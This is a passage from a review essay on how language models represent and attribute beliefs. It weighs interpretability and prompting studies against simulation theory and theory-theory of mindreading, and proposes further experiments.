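The model also arrives at stated and inferred beliefs differently. When a story had already stated Anna's belief, adding a sentence about what she could see left the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases. When the model had to infer her belief, its answer almost always changed with what she saw. In a separate test of GPT-4o-mini, the text stated Anna's belief and then described someone painting the object another colour. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time if she saw this, and the old one 84% of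 the time if she didn't.

This appears to fit theory-theory's prediction that beliefs from different sources end up in the same variable. But a belief variable should hold what Anna believes without affecting the model's answers about reality.

### The value slot is not a belief variable

To test this, Steele and colleagues used texts that contain a belief that conflicts with a fact. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. They found the directions that control the model's answer about her belief, then swapped activations along the same directions when the question was about reality.

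The swaps changed answers about reality almost as effectively as answers about belief. The paper's headline transfer rate is 89% to 95%, although its results for OLMo-2 average 87%. Transfer was also high at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, and when the questions were about materials instead of colours. The slot therefore seems to hold "blue" rather than "Anna believes it is blue".

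Some of this sharing is unsurprising, since the model has to produce the word "blue" whichever question it answers. So a swap that changes an answer from "blue" to "red" may not have changed a belief.

The directions that control the colour don't carry the distinction between belief and reality, even though the activations at the colour words contain it. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on those activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether each colour word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality, and it was right every time in layers 1 to 28. This information is easy to pick up because the colour comes after words such as "Anna believes".

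### Separate routers for belief and reality

If the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, something else in the model must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the end of the question, where the model selects which colour to report.

Suppose the text is the one about Anna's blue belief and the red cup, and it ends with "The cup is". The models usually answer "red". The researchers took activations from another text, in which someone believes that a different object is green, and copied a small part of them into the end of the question. There are two informative outcomes:

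- "Green" would mean that they had copied a colour.
- "Blue" would mean that they had copied an instruction to answer from the belief, which the model then applied to Anna.

The answer was "blue" in every case. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect on a question about Anna's belief, changing the answer from "blue" to "red". The researchers found these small sets of directions, which they call routers, in Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2.

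The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. Using each router for the other's task recovered at most 28% of the effect, and the two sets of directions were close to perpendicular.

The models also use these routers on ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the researchers removed the router for the question being asked.

| Model and question | Before | After |
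|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, what Anna thinks | 95.6 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, what is true | 100 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, what Anna thinks | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, what is true | 77 | 2 |

Without the belief router, the models mostly gave the true colour when asked what Anna thought. Removing the other router or random directions did little harm.

One control failed. Copying the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral, the result was too close to that of random directions to be informative. Steele and colleagues suspect that the copied activations were slightly unlike those the model normally produces.

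### Fiction, time and counterfactuals

*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the second paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), examines whether the routing is specific to belief. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that phrases such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "Anna believes" all open a mental space where things can differ from how they are now. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these phrases separately because they follow different logical rules.

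In the experiments, a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. The researchers found eight directions that select the alternative colour for one type of context, then used them on the others. They measured success with a transfer index:

index = (c − r) / (w − r)

Here c is how often the directions produce the alternative colour in a new type of context, w is how often they do so in their own type, and r is the rate for random directions. Subtracting r matters because random directions also changed 28% to 38% of answers. If w is 100%, c is 83% and r is 36%, the index is about 0.73.

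| Model | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers had decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages reached that threshold, but Qwen and Falcon fell below it in some runs. Directions trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not used in training. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well.

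Belief did not stand out from other types of context. Probes transferred better between similar types, such as the past and yesterday, than between less similar ones. But they transferred no worse between belief and hypothetical situations than between other contexts. If the models used separate machinery for belief, transfer between belief and other contexts should have been worse.

### Is it really one router?

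In these tests, each object had only one alternative to its real colour. Directions that encoded "don't answer from reality" would therefore transfer well between beliefs, paintings and the past, even if the model had a separate way of selecting each. A stricter test would give the cup one colour in reality, another in a painting and a third in Anna's belief. If the belief directions always selected the colour in her belief over the one in the painting, they would be doing more than rejecting reality. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled whether the routers for two such contexts are distinct.

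Their results on nested contexts suggest that models can be more selective. Suppose Anna used to think the cup was blue and now thinks it is red. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, the router for either belief had no effect on answers about the other. But in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the two beliefs shared a value slot, with a transfer score of 0.90. Results were similar for a painting within a belief and for one person's belief about what another believes. Models seem to reuse the slot and add a router when the text requires a finer distinction.

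The papers are harder to combine because they use different models. The transfer between types of context appeared in models with about 3 billion parameters. But according to the first paper, a model of this size couldn't reliably keep a belief and a conflicting fact apart, even with examples in the prompt. The evidence for separate routers comes from larger models, often with chatbot training. But the researchers repeated one control on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in all three a painting router selected the colour in the new text instead of copying its own.

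The stories are also very narrow, since nearly all are a short, fixed sequence of sentences followed by a question whose answer is a colour. Changing "believes" to "reckons" or "is convinced" left the belief router intact, but neither paper tests natural stories or questions about what Anna will do because of what she believes.

Another experiment in the second paper suggests that this omission matters. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping the directions that controlled the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed who received the object. A different set of directions controlled the recipient. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the first set also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

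No one in these texts had a false belief. But if beliefs work the same way, a swap that makes the model report that Anna thinks the cup is red might not change how it predicts she will act. The value slot would then explain how models answer one kind of question, but it would not play the role in action that theory-theorists require of a belief.

### Looking for theory-of-mind units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience to look for belief-specific machinery. They gave ten chat models the ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from a brain-imaging study. They picked the 1% of units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded most strongly to the belief stories compared with the photograph stories. Then they disabled these units and tested the models on ToMi.

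Disabling the theory-of-mind units did more damage than disabling random units in four of the ten models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct. In others, such as Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, it made no clear difference. The same approach worked for language units in every model tested. Twenty short stories may be too few to find theory-of-mind units reliably, or the models may differ in how they organise the task.

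*On Emergent Social World Models* used a much larger set of stories, with 100 for each condition, which GPT-5 wrote based on earlier brain-imaging studies. The controls for the belief stories included outdated pictures and timetables, descriptions of people, and events with hidden mechanical causes. A stricter selection rule required a unit to respond differently to belief stories than to every type of control, so that it couldn't qualify just by responding to names or people.

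The researchers disabled the selected units in 20 models, and accuracy fell both on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about what speakers mean. They compared this with disabling an equal number of the units that distinguished least between the two kinds of story. The difference in how much accuracy fell was reliable but small. On the scale of their statistical model, it was 0.06 for theory-of-mind tasks, compared with a total drop of 0.25. They also couldn't show that disabling the selected units harmed the understanding of speakers more than it harmed general language ability.

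Object tracking often suffered most, while verbal analogies were less affected in several cases. The units had responded more to belief stories than to the controls, but that doesn't show they are specific to belief, because false-belief stories may require more tracking of people and objects than a description of a timetable does.

These studies and Sahin's thesis could both be right. Sahin looked for heads that matter in both belief and photograph stories, whereas the unit searches look for units that respond more strongly to belief stories than to photograph stories. A model could have a large mechanism shared by both kinds of story and some units that respond more strongly to belief stories. To find out what those units contribute, researchers would have to disable them and compare the model's performance on belief and photograph questions of equal difficulty.

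### Damaging a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a model's parameters instead of its activations. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would affect performance on theory-of-mind questions and selected the most sensitive parameters. They excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, then replaced the remaining selected parameters with the average value of the parameters around them. Changing about 0.001% of parameters substantially reduced scores in most models. In Llama-3-8B, average accuracy fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while random changes had little effect.

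The scores on individual tasks don't support treating this as evidence that a tiny part of the model is dedicated to theory of mind. The questions came from Kosinski's tests, which include controls where the character knows the truth, such as one where the character opens the container and looks inside. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, false belief about contents | 66 | 32 |
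| Qwen2-7B, false belief about contents | 50 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, character looks inside | 75 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, false belief about contents | 87.5 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, character looks inside | 41 | 17 |

In Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the damage left accuracy on false-belief questions intact or improved it, but made accuracy much lower when the character had a true belief. A model that had lost a concept of belief shouldn't get better at false-belief questions, but one that had become worse at using a story's details might, if it fell back on the usual answer to such questions.

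The damaged models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most scored lower on MMLU. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to rotary position embedding, a method that rotates the vectors attention heads compare to give the heads information about the distance between words. The sensitive parameters were concentrated in the parts of the model that handle this information. Changing them also disturbed a common pattern in which heads direct spare attention to the first word of the text. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this method, had no comparable set of parameters, and its average score rose slightly after the same treatment.

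The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers tried many levels of damage and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind scores most. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about a fifth, though they describe the effect on general text prediction as small.

Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, presented the study as showing how models form internal "beliefs". The study better supports the more modest claim that models need to track where words are to answer questions about a story. All three theories of mindreading would predict that.

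### Which theories predict sharing?

The evidence counts most clearly against a dedicated module that handles every step of a belief question. In the models studied so far, the parts that hold the answer and select its context also work for questions that don't involve beliefs. A smaller module could still exist at an earlier stage, where the model works out what Anna knows from what she saw. In a related experiment in Steele's second paper, directions for inferred beliefs in Qwen2.5-14B gave almost complete control over colours that the model had to infer about a painting. But those colours didn't depend on what anyone saw, so the experiment doesn't test the step from seeing to believing.

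Theory-theory doesn't require a dedicated module, and the other accounts all predict some sharing.

| Context | Dedicated belief module | General concept of representation | Simulation by pretence | Simple indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph or painting | separate | shared | shared | shared |
| A hypothetical situation | separate | sharing not required | shared | shared |
| The past | separate | sharing not required | possibly shared | shared |

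Perner's concept of representation covers pictures and signs as well as beliefs, so his theory predicts Sahin's result. It doesn't explain why the same directions work for "yesterday the cup was blue", because yesterday's cup doesn't represent anything. Perner also holds that children can keep past, pretend and pictured situations apart before they understand representation. Steele and colleagues' finding resembles that earlier ability more than it resembles a concept of belief.

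Simulation theorists could argue that a model enters Anna's viewpoint the same way it enters a film or a hypothetical situation. The router would then help with quarantine by keeping the real colour out of the answer. A simulator must also reason within the pretend situation, but most of the colour texts only require the model to retrieve a value. A better test would use a film in which someone carries a bag of keys to a car. If researchers altered the model's inference that things move with their containers, a simulator's answers should change in the same way for the film, Anna's beliefs and reality.

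**Simple indexing** needs the fewest assumptions. The model could store each colour with a tag for its context, such as "Anna", "painting" or "yesterday", and use the question to select a tag. This would account for most of the colour results without pretence or a concept of belief. It is also close to what minimal accounts need for storing registrations, although the tags alone don't explain how a registration forms or affects action.

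Belief and the past allow different inferences, which could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the cup is also the trophy that Ben won, but Anna doesn't know this. If the cup was blue yesterday, so was the trophy, but Anna can believe the cup is blue without believing the trophy is. A model that treats "Anna believes" and "yesterday" as interchangeable tags should substitute "the trophy" for "the cup" in both cases. If it does so only for yesterday, it must have something more than the shared router. Steele and colleagues note that their texts contain no such substitutions.

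Beliefs also guide action, whereas photographs and past states do so only if someone knows about them. Suppose Ben's photograph shows the keys in the drawer, but Anna later saw him move them to the bag. She will look for them in the bag. Researchers could swap the directions for the photograph's content and for Anna's belief separately, and ask each time where she will look. If both swaps changed the answer, the model would be treating any stored location as a guide to action. If only the belief swap did, the model would be treating Anna's belief as a cause of what she does, even if it stored the belief and the photograph in the same way.

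## Do models attribute beliefs with the machinery they use for themselves?

Shared parts, such as the value slot that Steele and colleagues found, are weak evidence for simulation. To favour simulation, an experiment would have to show that a model works out what Anna thinks by working out what it would think in her place.

### Rewriting Noor's story as "your" story

Aoki and Kawahara looked for this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using BigToM stories like the one about Noor and the oat milk. For each false-belief story, they had GPT-4o-mini write two versions about "you".

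| Version | Events | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk and misses the swap | What does Noor believe is in it? | oat milk |
| "You", swap removed | You fill the pitcher with oat milk | What do you believe is in it? | oat milk |
| "You", swap seen | You fill the pitcher with oat milk and see the swap | What do you believe is in it? | almond milk |

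Aoki and Kawahara recorded the residual stream at the last position of each version. The vector is x for the original, y for the "you" version without the swap, and y* for the "you" version in which you see the swap. The answers were labelled "a" and "b", so they averaged y and y* each over both orders of the options to remove information about the letters.

If the model puts itself in Noor's position, they reasoned, x should contain something like y. They therefore trained a matrix W, which they call a perspective projection, to turn x into y. It minimises

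Σ ‖Wx − y‖² + λ‖W‖².

The sum is the error over the training stories, and the second term keeps the entries of W small.

They then looked for a state close to x whose projection resembles y*. This new state, x′, minimises

‖Wx′ − y*‖² + α‖x′ − x‖²,

which has the solution

x′ = (WᵀW + αI)⁻¹(Wᵀy* + αx).

The smaller α is, the more x can change. Aoki and Kawahara replaced x with x′ while the model was answering the question about Noor. If the model uses the projected state, its answer should change from "oat milk" to "almond milk". As a control, they repeated the procedure with y as the target, which should not change the answer. The net effect is the proportion of answers that changed with y* minus the proportion that changed with y, and is ideally 1.

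The largest net effect was 0.23 in Llama and 0.20 in Qwen, both at layer 75 of 80. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation theory may partly explain how these models attribute beliefs.

### Why a net effect of 0.23 is weak evidence

The models answered 198 and 196 of the 200 original stories correctly. Aoki and Kawahara trained the projection on about 160 of these (80%) and tested it on the other 40. In both models, x and y are lists of 8,192 numbers, so W has about 67 million entries. With so few examples, many matrices would fit the training stories almost perfectly. Subtracting the control removes some of the error this causes, but it can't show that the fitted matrix captures a change of perspective.

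With 40 test stories, 0.23 means that about nine more answers changed with y* than with y. It is also the highest value from 176 combinations of layer and α, and it was not confirmed on separate stories. In Llama, the same α gave 0.03 at layer 80 and −0.05 at layer 70. Positive values outnumber negative ones in the later layers, so the effect is probably not all noise, but 0.23 likely overstates it.

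The published equations are also inconsistent, because they multiply by W from the right when fitting it and from the left when intervening. This may be only a slip in notation, but if the code did the same, the intervention used the transpose of the fitted matrix, which is a different map.

A larger problem is that Aoki and Kawahara changed two things at once, removing the unseen event and replacing Noor with "you". The answer might move towards "almond milk" simply because y* comes from a story whose answer is almond milk. Other target stories would test this.

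| Target story | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Noor, not "you", sees the swap, with the projection trained on third-person stories that leave out the unseen event | Taking the model's own viewpoint plays no part |
| Nobody is present, and the pitcher contains almond milk | No viewpoint is needed at all |

The late peak makes the second possibility more plausible. In the closely related Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues found that the final position held the answer itself after layer 56. A change at layer 75 may therefore act on the answer after the model has computed what Noor believes.

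The "you" stories also ask what you *believe*. In Gordon's version of simulation, people answer that question by considering what is in the pitcher. To test his version, researchers would compare Noor's story with one that asks only "What is in the pitcher?"

### Is "you" the model itself?

The experiment assumes that a model treats a story about "you" as a story about itself. *Slot Machines* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It used probes to read how a model represents the traits of people described in a conversation. When the user or the assistant described themselves, the model represented their traits in almost the same way as a third person's. Larger models, including one with 235 billion parameters, showed no special treatment of self-descriptions either. A shared format would fit simulation, but it would fit just as well if the model applied the same theory to everyone.

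*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, to compare the assistant, the characters it role-plays and characters in stories. Role-played characters kept a core of features associated with the assistant, while characters in written stories lacked it. This makes it less likely that a model works out what Anna thinks by having the assistant play her. The finding doesn't rule out simulation by a subsystem, such as the one that tracks objects in the story.

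If models worked out what others know by drawing on what they know themselves, they should also be good at judging their own knowledge. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a text game about objects hidden in containers. The model plays as "you", with a teammate and two opponents. At the end of each scenario, it learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. It can then ask another player for information, tell them something, or pass. It loses points for asking or telling, so it should ask only when it doesn't know the answer and tell only when its teammate needs help.

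When the models had to act without writing out any reasoning, recent ones matched humans at judging what a teammate knew. None did much better than chance at judging whether they themselves might be out of date. The ten human participants did about equally well on both. Ackerman then asked six models directly about the players' knowledge:

| Model | Does your teammate know? | Do you know? |
|---|---|---|
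| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 100% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Average of all six | 95.0% | 61.5% |

The models understood the game, since their average accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. Some models also reached human level when they could reason in writing first. They did better when they wrote about the player as "I" than as "you", although when they used "I" heavily, they often also insisted that they knew things.

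These results count against a version of simulation theory, such as Goldman's, in which a model first identifies its own state of knowledge and then assigns it to someone else. But the two tasks were not quite parallel. The text described the change when the teammate missed it, but couldn't when the player missed it, because the player was outside the room. In that case, the model had to realise without being told that something might have happened. A fairer comparison would also leave open what happened while the teammate was away.

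Training a model to predict its own behaviour doesn't easily fill this gap. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that such training improved models' predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. On one benchmark, the training made that behaviour more typical of models in general, so some of the improvement required no knowledge of the particular model.

### What happens to pretend inputs

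Simulation also requires pretend beliefs. To predict what Darwin would say about light, a simulator has to reason from the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined what happens inside models that play such characters. For each of ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

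They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, then scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it barely changed which statements the probe classified as true. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which trained the model on a description of the character's outlook and then on reflections in the character's voice, raised it by 0.12.

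The researchers also wrote one of the character's false beliefs as if the model had said it, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Llama 3.3 70B after | Stood by the belief when challenged | Reasoned from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 62% | 70% |

The small change in the probe's score is not evidence against simulation. Someone who imagines that the keys are in the drawer doesn't start to believe it, so a probe shouldn't classify a pretend belief as true. Simulation requires the pretend belief to enter the model's ordinary reasoning. The 35% figure is more of a problem, since it suggests that lightly trained models often fail to work out what follows from a character's beliefs. Role-playing models can also reveal facts their characters couldn't know.

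Models do better when a prompt asserts a particular false fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used prompts designed to persuade Llama 3.3 70B of claims such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied these claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. But it often dropped them when challenged, and its activations still distinguished them from facts it had learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. When a prompt contained a false fact, a method that translates middle-layer activations into words produced words such as "false" and "wrong" more often.

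Models can therefore reason from an assumption while marking it as untrue, which is what a pretend input requires. Neither study tested whether models use this ability to attribute beliefs. Models would need it to follow fiction or hypothetical questions even if they understood other people by applying a theory.

### Does a model's own view affect what it attributes?

Simulation predicts that changing a model's own preferences or opinions will sometimes change those it attributes to others, because quarantine is imperfect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, came close to testing this in negotiations between AI agents. Each agent had a private table showing how many points it would get for each of five issues. After the negotiation, another model read the transcript and had to name one negotiator's top priority. This reader had its own points table, and the researchers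 changed only that table.

The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when its table was opposed, although the transcript was the same. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a different tone made a difference of 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the reader projected its own interests onto the negotiator.

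A simulator with poor quarantine would do this, but so would a model that was unsure of the answer and copied the highest number from a table in its prompt. Accuracy was 53.8% with a baseline table, so most of the effect came from the case where the reader's own table contained the answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the reader that the table belongs to somebody else. If its answers still shifted, the effect would have little to do with the reader's own interests. The experiment also tested preferences rather than beliefs, and the prompt supplied those preferences.

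Opinions provide weaker evidence. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with various statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed in only about 10% of cases. A model would show this pattern if it used its own opinion to predict other people's, but also if it knew what most people think and had learned to agree with them.

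### Speaking and listening

A simple way to interpret what someone says is to simulate them. You imagine yourself in various situations, work out in which you would say the same thing, and conclude that the speaker is in one of those. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do something like this, using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it.

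They tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. Like people, the models mostly judged such sentences to be worse than ordinary ones but better than outright contradictions. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. When a character called Robin read "It is raining" from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, the models' acceptance rate rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without.

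To find out where these judgements came from, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations Robin might be in and four things she might say. They first asked how likely she was to say each sentence in each situation. In a separate prompt, they gave the models a sentence and asked how likely each situation was. Let S(u | s) be the probability that a speaker in situation s says sentence u. A listener who reasons from the speaker should follow

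L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand. The listener should therefore rule out any situation in which the speaker would never say the sentence.

The models often broke this rule. Suppose Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she would say, most of the models ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that it is" and predicted that she would say it was not safe. But when asked where the paradoxical sentence might have come from, the same models accepted Robin's situation as a source. Each model was run with and without reasoning, and the two sets of judgements matched in all 12 situations for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

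Reasoning made the mismatch worse. Models in each family accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out for the speaker when they answered without reasoning, and between 27% and 58% with it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests why the mismatch grew. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling a rule about such sentences and applying it.

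This result counts against simulation in this task because a simulator's judgements as a listener come from what it would say as a speaker, so the two should agree. It counts equally against theory-theory, because someone using a general theory of speakers would reason backwards from what people say to what they think by the same formula. A rule about only one kind of sentence is neither a simulation nor a theory of belief.

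The conclusion may not extend to other tasks, for two reasons. First, philosophers have written about Moore's paradox for decades, so models can recall a rule for it and may interpret ordinary remarks differently. Second, the speaker questions were also about what Robin would say. A stricter test would put the model in her situation and record what the model itself says.

### Asking a model to take someone's perspective

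Several prompting methods draw on simulation theory, and some work well. The best known is SimToM, from *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The model first lists the events a character knows about. It then receives only those events in a second prompt and answers a question about what the character thinks. On false-belief questions from ToMi, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5% to 87.75%. For GPT-3.5, putting both steps in a single prompt helped much less than using two prompts.

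Such gains show that a model can follow instructions to simulate, but not how it answers without them. If anything, the low starting score suggests that GPT-4 wasn't reliably separating the character's knowledge from its own, although a model that simulates badly by default could also score low.

The second prompt also makes the question much easier. Once the story leaves out Ben moving the keys, "drawer" is the right answer to both "Where are the keys?" and "Where does Anna think they are?", so a model that always reported where the story says the keys are would get it right. SimToM does the quarantining in the text, so its success can't show that the model can do it internally.

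Models can also improve without having the unseen event removed. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) kept the whole story in view and asked models to write down what the character does and doesn't know before answering. In their tests of GPT-3.5, this did better than SimToM on false-belief questions from all three benchmarks.

| Method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41.1% | 64.6% | 10.8% |
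| "Think step by step" | 56.1% | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| SimToM | 70.4% | 81.0% | 27.0% |
| PICTURE | 86.0% | 83.5% | 58.1% |

The last benchmark, FANToM, uses conversations that people leave and rejoin. In another experiment, Jeon and Lee added "does not know that" to the description of each event a character had missed. This improved answers about false beliefs without worsening answers about true ones. An explicit statement of ignorance helps a model that applies principles about knowledge at least as much as one that simulates. SimToM may also have done worse partly because it requires output in a strict format.

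Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, used an even more direct instruction. They made a model begin its answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", replacing "Sally" with the name of the character in the question. On a benchmark of conversations, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 54.9% to 67.5%, compared with 64.0% for "Let's think step-by-step". But when they put the sentence at the end of the prompt instead, accuracy fell to 51.6%.

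The wording also mattered. When Shinoda and colleagues replaced the character's name with "others" in a further test on the same benchmark, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the instruction switched on a general ability to simulate, its effect should not depend so heavily on its position and wording. It may help mainly by keeping the model's written reasoning on the right character.

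### A decisive test

The most direct test would be to change how a model itself reasons and see whether the beliefs it attributes to others change in the same way. No one appears to have run this test yet, although suitable tools now exist.

False facts are the easiest thing to change, but the results depend on the method. Slocum and colleagues found that editing a model's weights directly often changed one consequence of a fact and left others alone. Training on tens of thousands of invented articles and textbook passages worked better than direct editing or prompting. The trained model used the false fact in related reasoning and usually defended it, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

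Sutradhar and Roger adapted this training so that a single model would accept whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. When challenged, it abandoned a fact more easily than a model trained on that one fact alone. This method would let researchers test for simulation by adding a fact to the prompt or removing it, without changing the weights, and comparing what the model attributes to Anna each time.

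Even so, changing a fact can't distinguish simulation from theory-theory, because theory-theory can include the principle that people know common facts. Researchers would need to change a rule of reasoning without ever stating it, so that the model has no reason to think other people know the rule.

Suppose the researchers trained a model on short puzzles in which things left in a blue bag stay behind when someone moves the bag, while things in a red bag move with it as usual. None of the puzzles would mention what anyone thinks. The researchers would then return to the story in which Anna watches Ben carry her keys from the kitchen to the car in a closed bag.

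| Question | Simulation | Separate principles about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bag: where are the keys? | kitchen | kitchen |
| Blue bag: where does Anna think they are? | kitchen | car |
| Red bag: where does Anna think they are? | car | car |

The red bag would show whether the training had damaged the model's reasoning in general. Researchers could measure how far the mistake carries over by dividing the change in the model's answers about Anna by the change in its own answers. If "kitchen" rose from 2% to 90% of its own answers and from 2% to 80% of those about Anna, the ratio would be 78/88, or about 0.89. The ratio should be close to 1 for a simulator and close to 0 for a model with separate principles.

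The model might instead learn to answer "kitchen" to any question about a blue bag. To check, researchers could have Ben write a note in the story saying that the keys are in the car. The model should still answer "car" when asked what the note says. Even then, a high ratio would not rule out a theory that relies on the model's general reasoning.

Researchers could also reverse the training, using puzzles in which the mistake appears only in what people think. If the model then made the mistake when reasoning about Anna's beliefs but not about the keys themselves, it could attribute conclusions that its own reasoning doesn't reach. The training might have created that separation, so researchers would have to compare the result with the model's behavior before the training. If the mistake also spread to the model's own answers, that would suggest that a single process produces both its own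 conclusions and the ones it attributes to others.

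## What mistakes reveal: reality bias and the curse of knowledge

Training a model to reason wrongly about blue bags would create a mistake on purpose, but people and models also make mistakes without such training. These mistakes can be better evidence about mechanism than correct answers, because theory-theory and simulation theory make different predictions about how mindreading goes wrong.

Reality bias means answering a question about a belief with the true state of the world, as when a child points to the cupboard that really holds Maxi's chocolate. The curse of knowledge is broader, covering any case in which people's own knowledge distorts their judgement about someone who lacks it, even if they still get the answer right. Simulation theorists explain both as failures to quarantine one's own beliefs, that is, to keep them out of the simulation of the other person. If people use a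 theory of mind instead, some of their errors should come from flaws in that theory.

### The argument from error

Saxe (2005) illustrates the idea in *Against simulation* with a spiral waterslide that ends above a pool. Many people think that an inner tube leaving the slide will keep curving through the air. Someone who tested this with a scale model might misjudge the landing point, but their errors would fall on both sides of it. Errors that all go in one direction suggest a false belief about how things move. Saxe argues that errors about minds are systematic in the same way, because people hold an oversimplified theory of how minds work.

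Stich and Nichols were the first to use this argument against simulation theory, and in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995) they restate it in terms of what predictors know. If people predict others by using a theory, gaps in the theory should lead to wrong predictions, but if they simulate others with their own minds, it shouldn't matter what they know about psychology. In one of their examples, participants took a test and experimenters told them they were unusually good at the task. About an hour later, the experimenters explained that the results were fake, but participants still thought they would be good at it. When Stich and Nichols described this experiment to students, most predicted the wrong outcome. The students would probably have reacted as the participants did, so a simulation should have given them the right answer.

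Goldman and other simulation theorists replied that the students had simulated with the wrong inputs. Paul Harris pointed out that the participants had an hour to get used to the false result, while the students heard about the result and the deception together. Stich and Nichols then informally tested a handful of students, presenting the information in two stages, and most still got it wrong. They also warn that pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so simulation theorists must specify in advance which differences matter, or no error could count against their theory.

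Saxe describes an experiment by Ruffman that is harder to explain by wrong inputs. A child and an adult see a dish of red and green beads and another of yellow beads. Someone moves a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most four-year-olds answer "red", and none answers "yellow". If they had simulated the adult but wrongly included their own knowledge, they would have answered "green". Saxe concludes that they follow the false rule that someone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it.

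Researchers could give language models a similar test. Suppose a room has a drawer, a bag and a cupboard. Ben tells Anna that he will put the keys in either the drawer or the bag, and he puts them in the bag while she is out. The researchers then ask the model where Anna thinks the keys are.

| How the model answers | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| It represents her ignorance correctly | the drawer or the bag, but she doesn't know which |
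| Its own knowledge leaks in | bag |
| It follows the rule that ignorant people are wrong | drawer |
| It guesses | any of the three |

A model could easily learn this rule from fiction, where characters who miss something often end up mistaken. If it consistently answered "drawer", that would be evidence that it has a theory, though a poor one.

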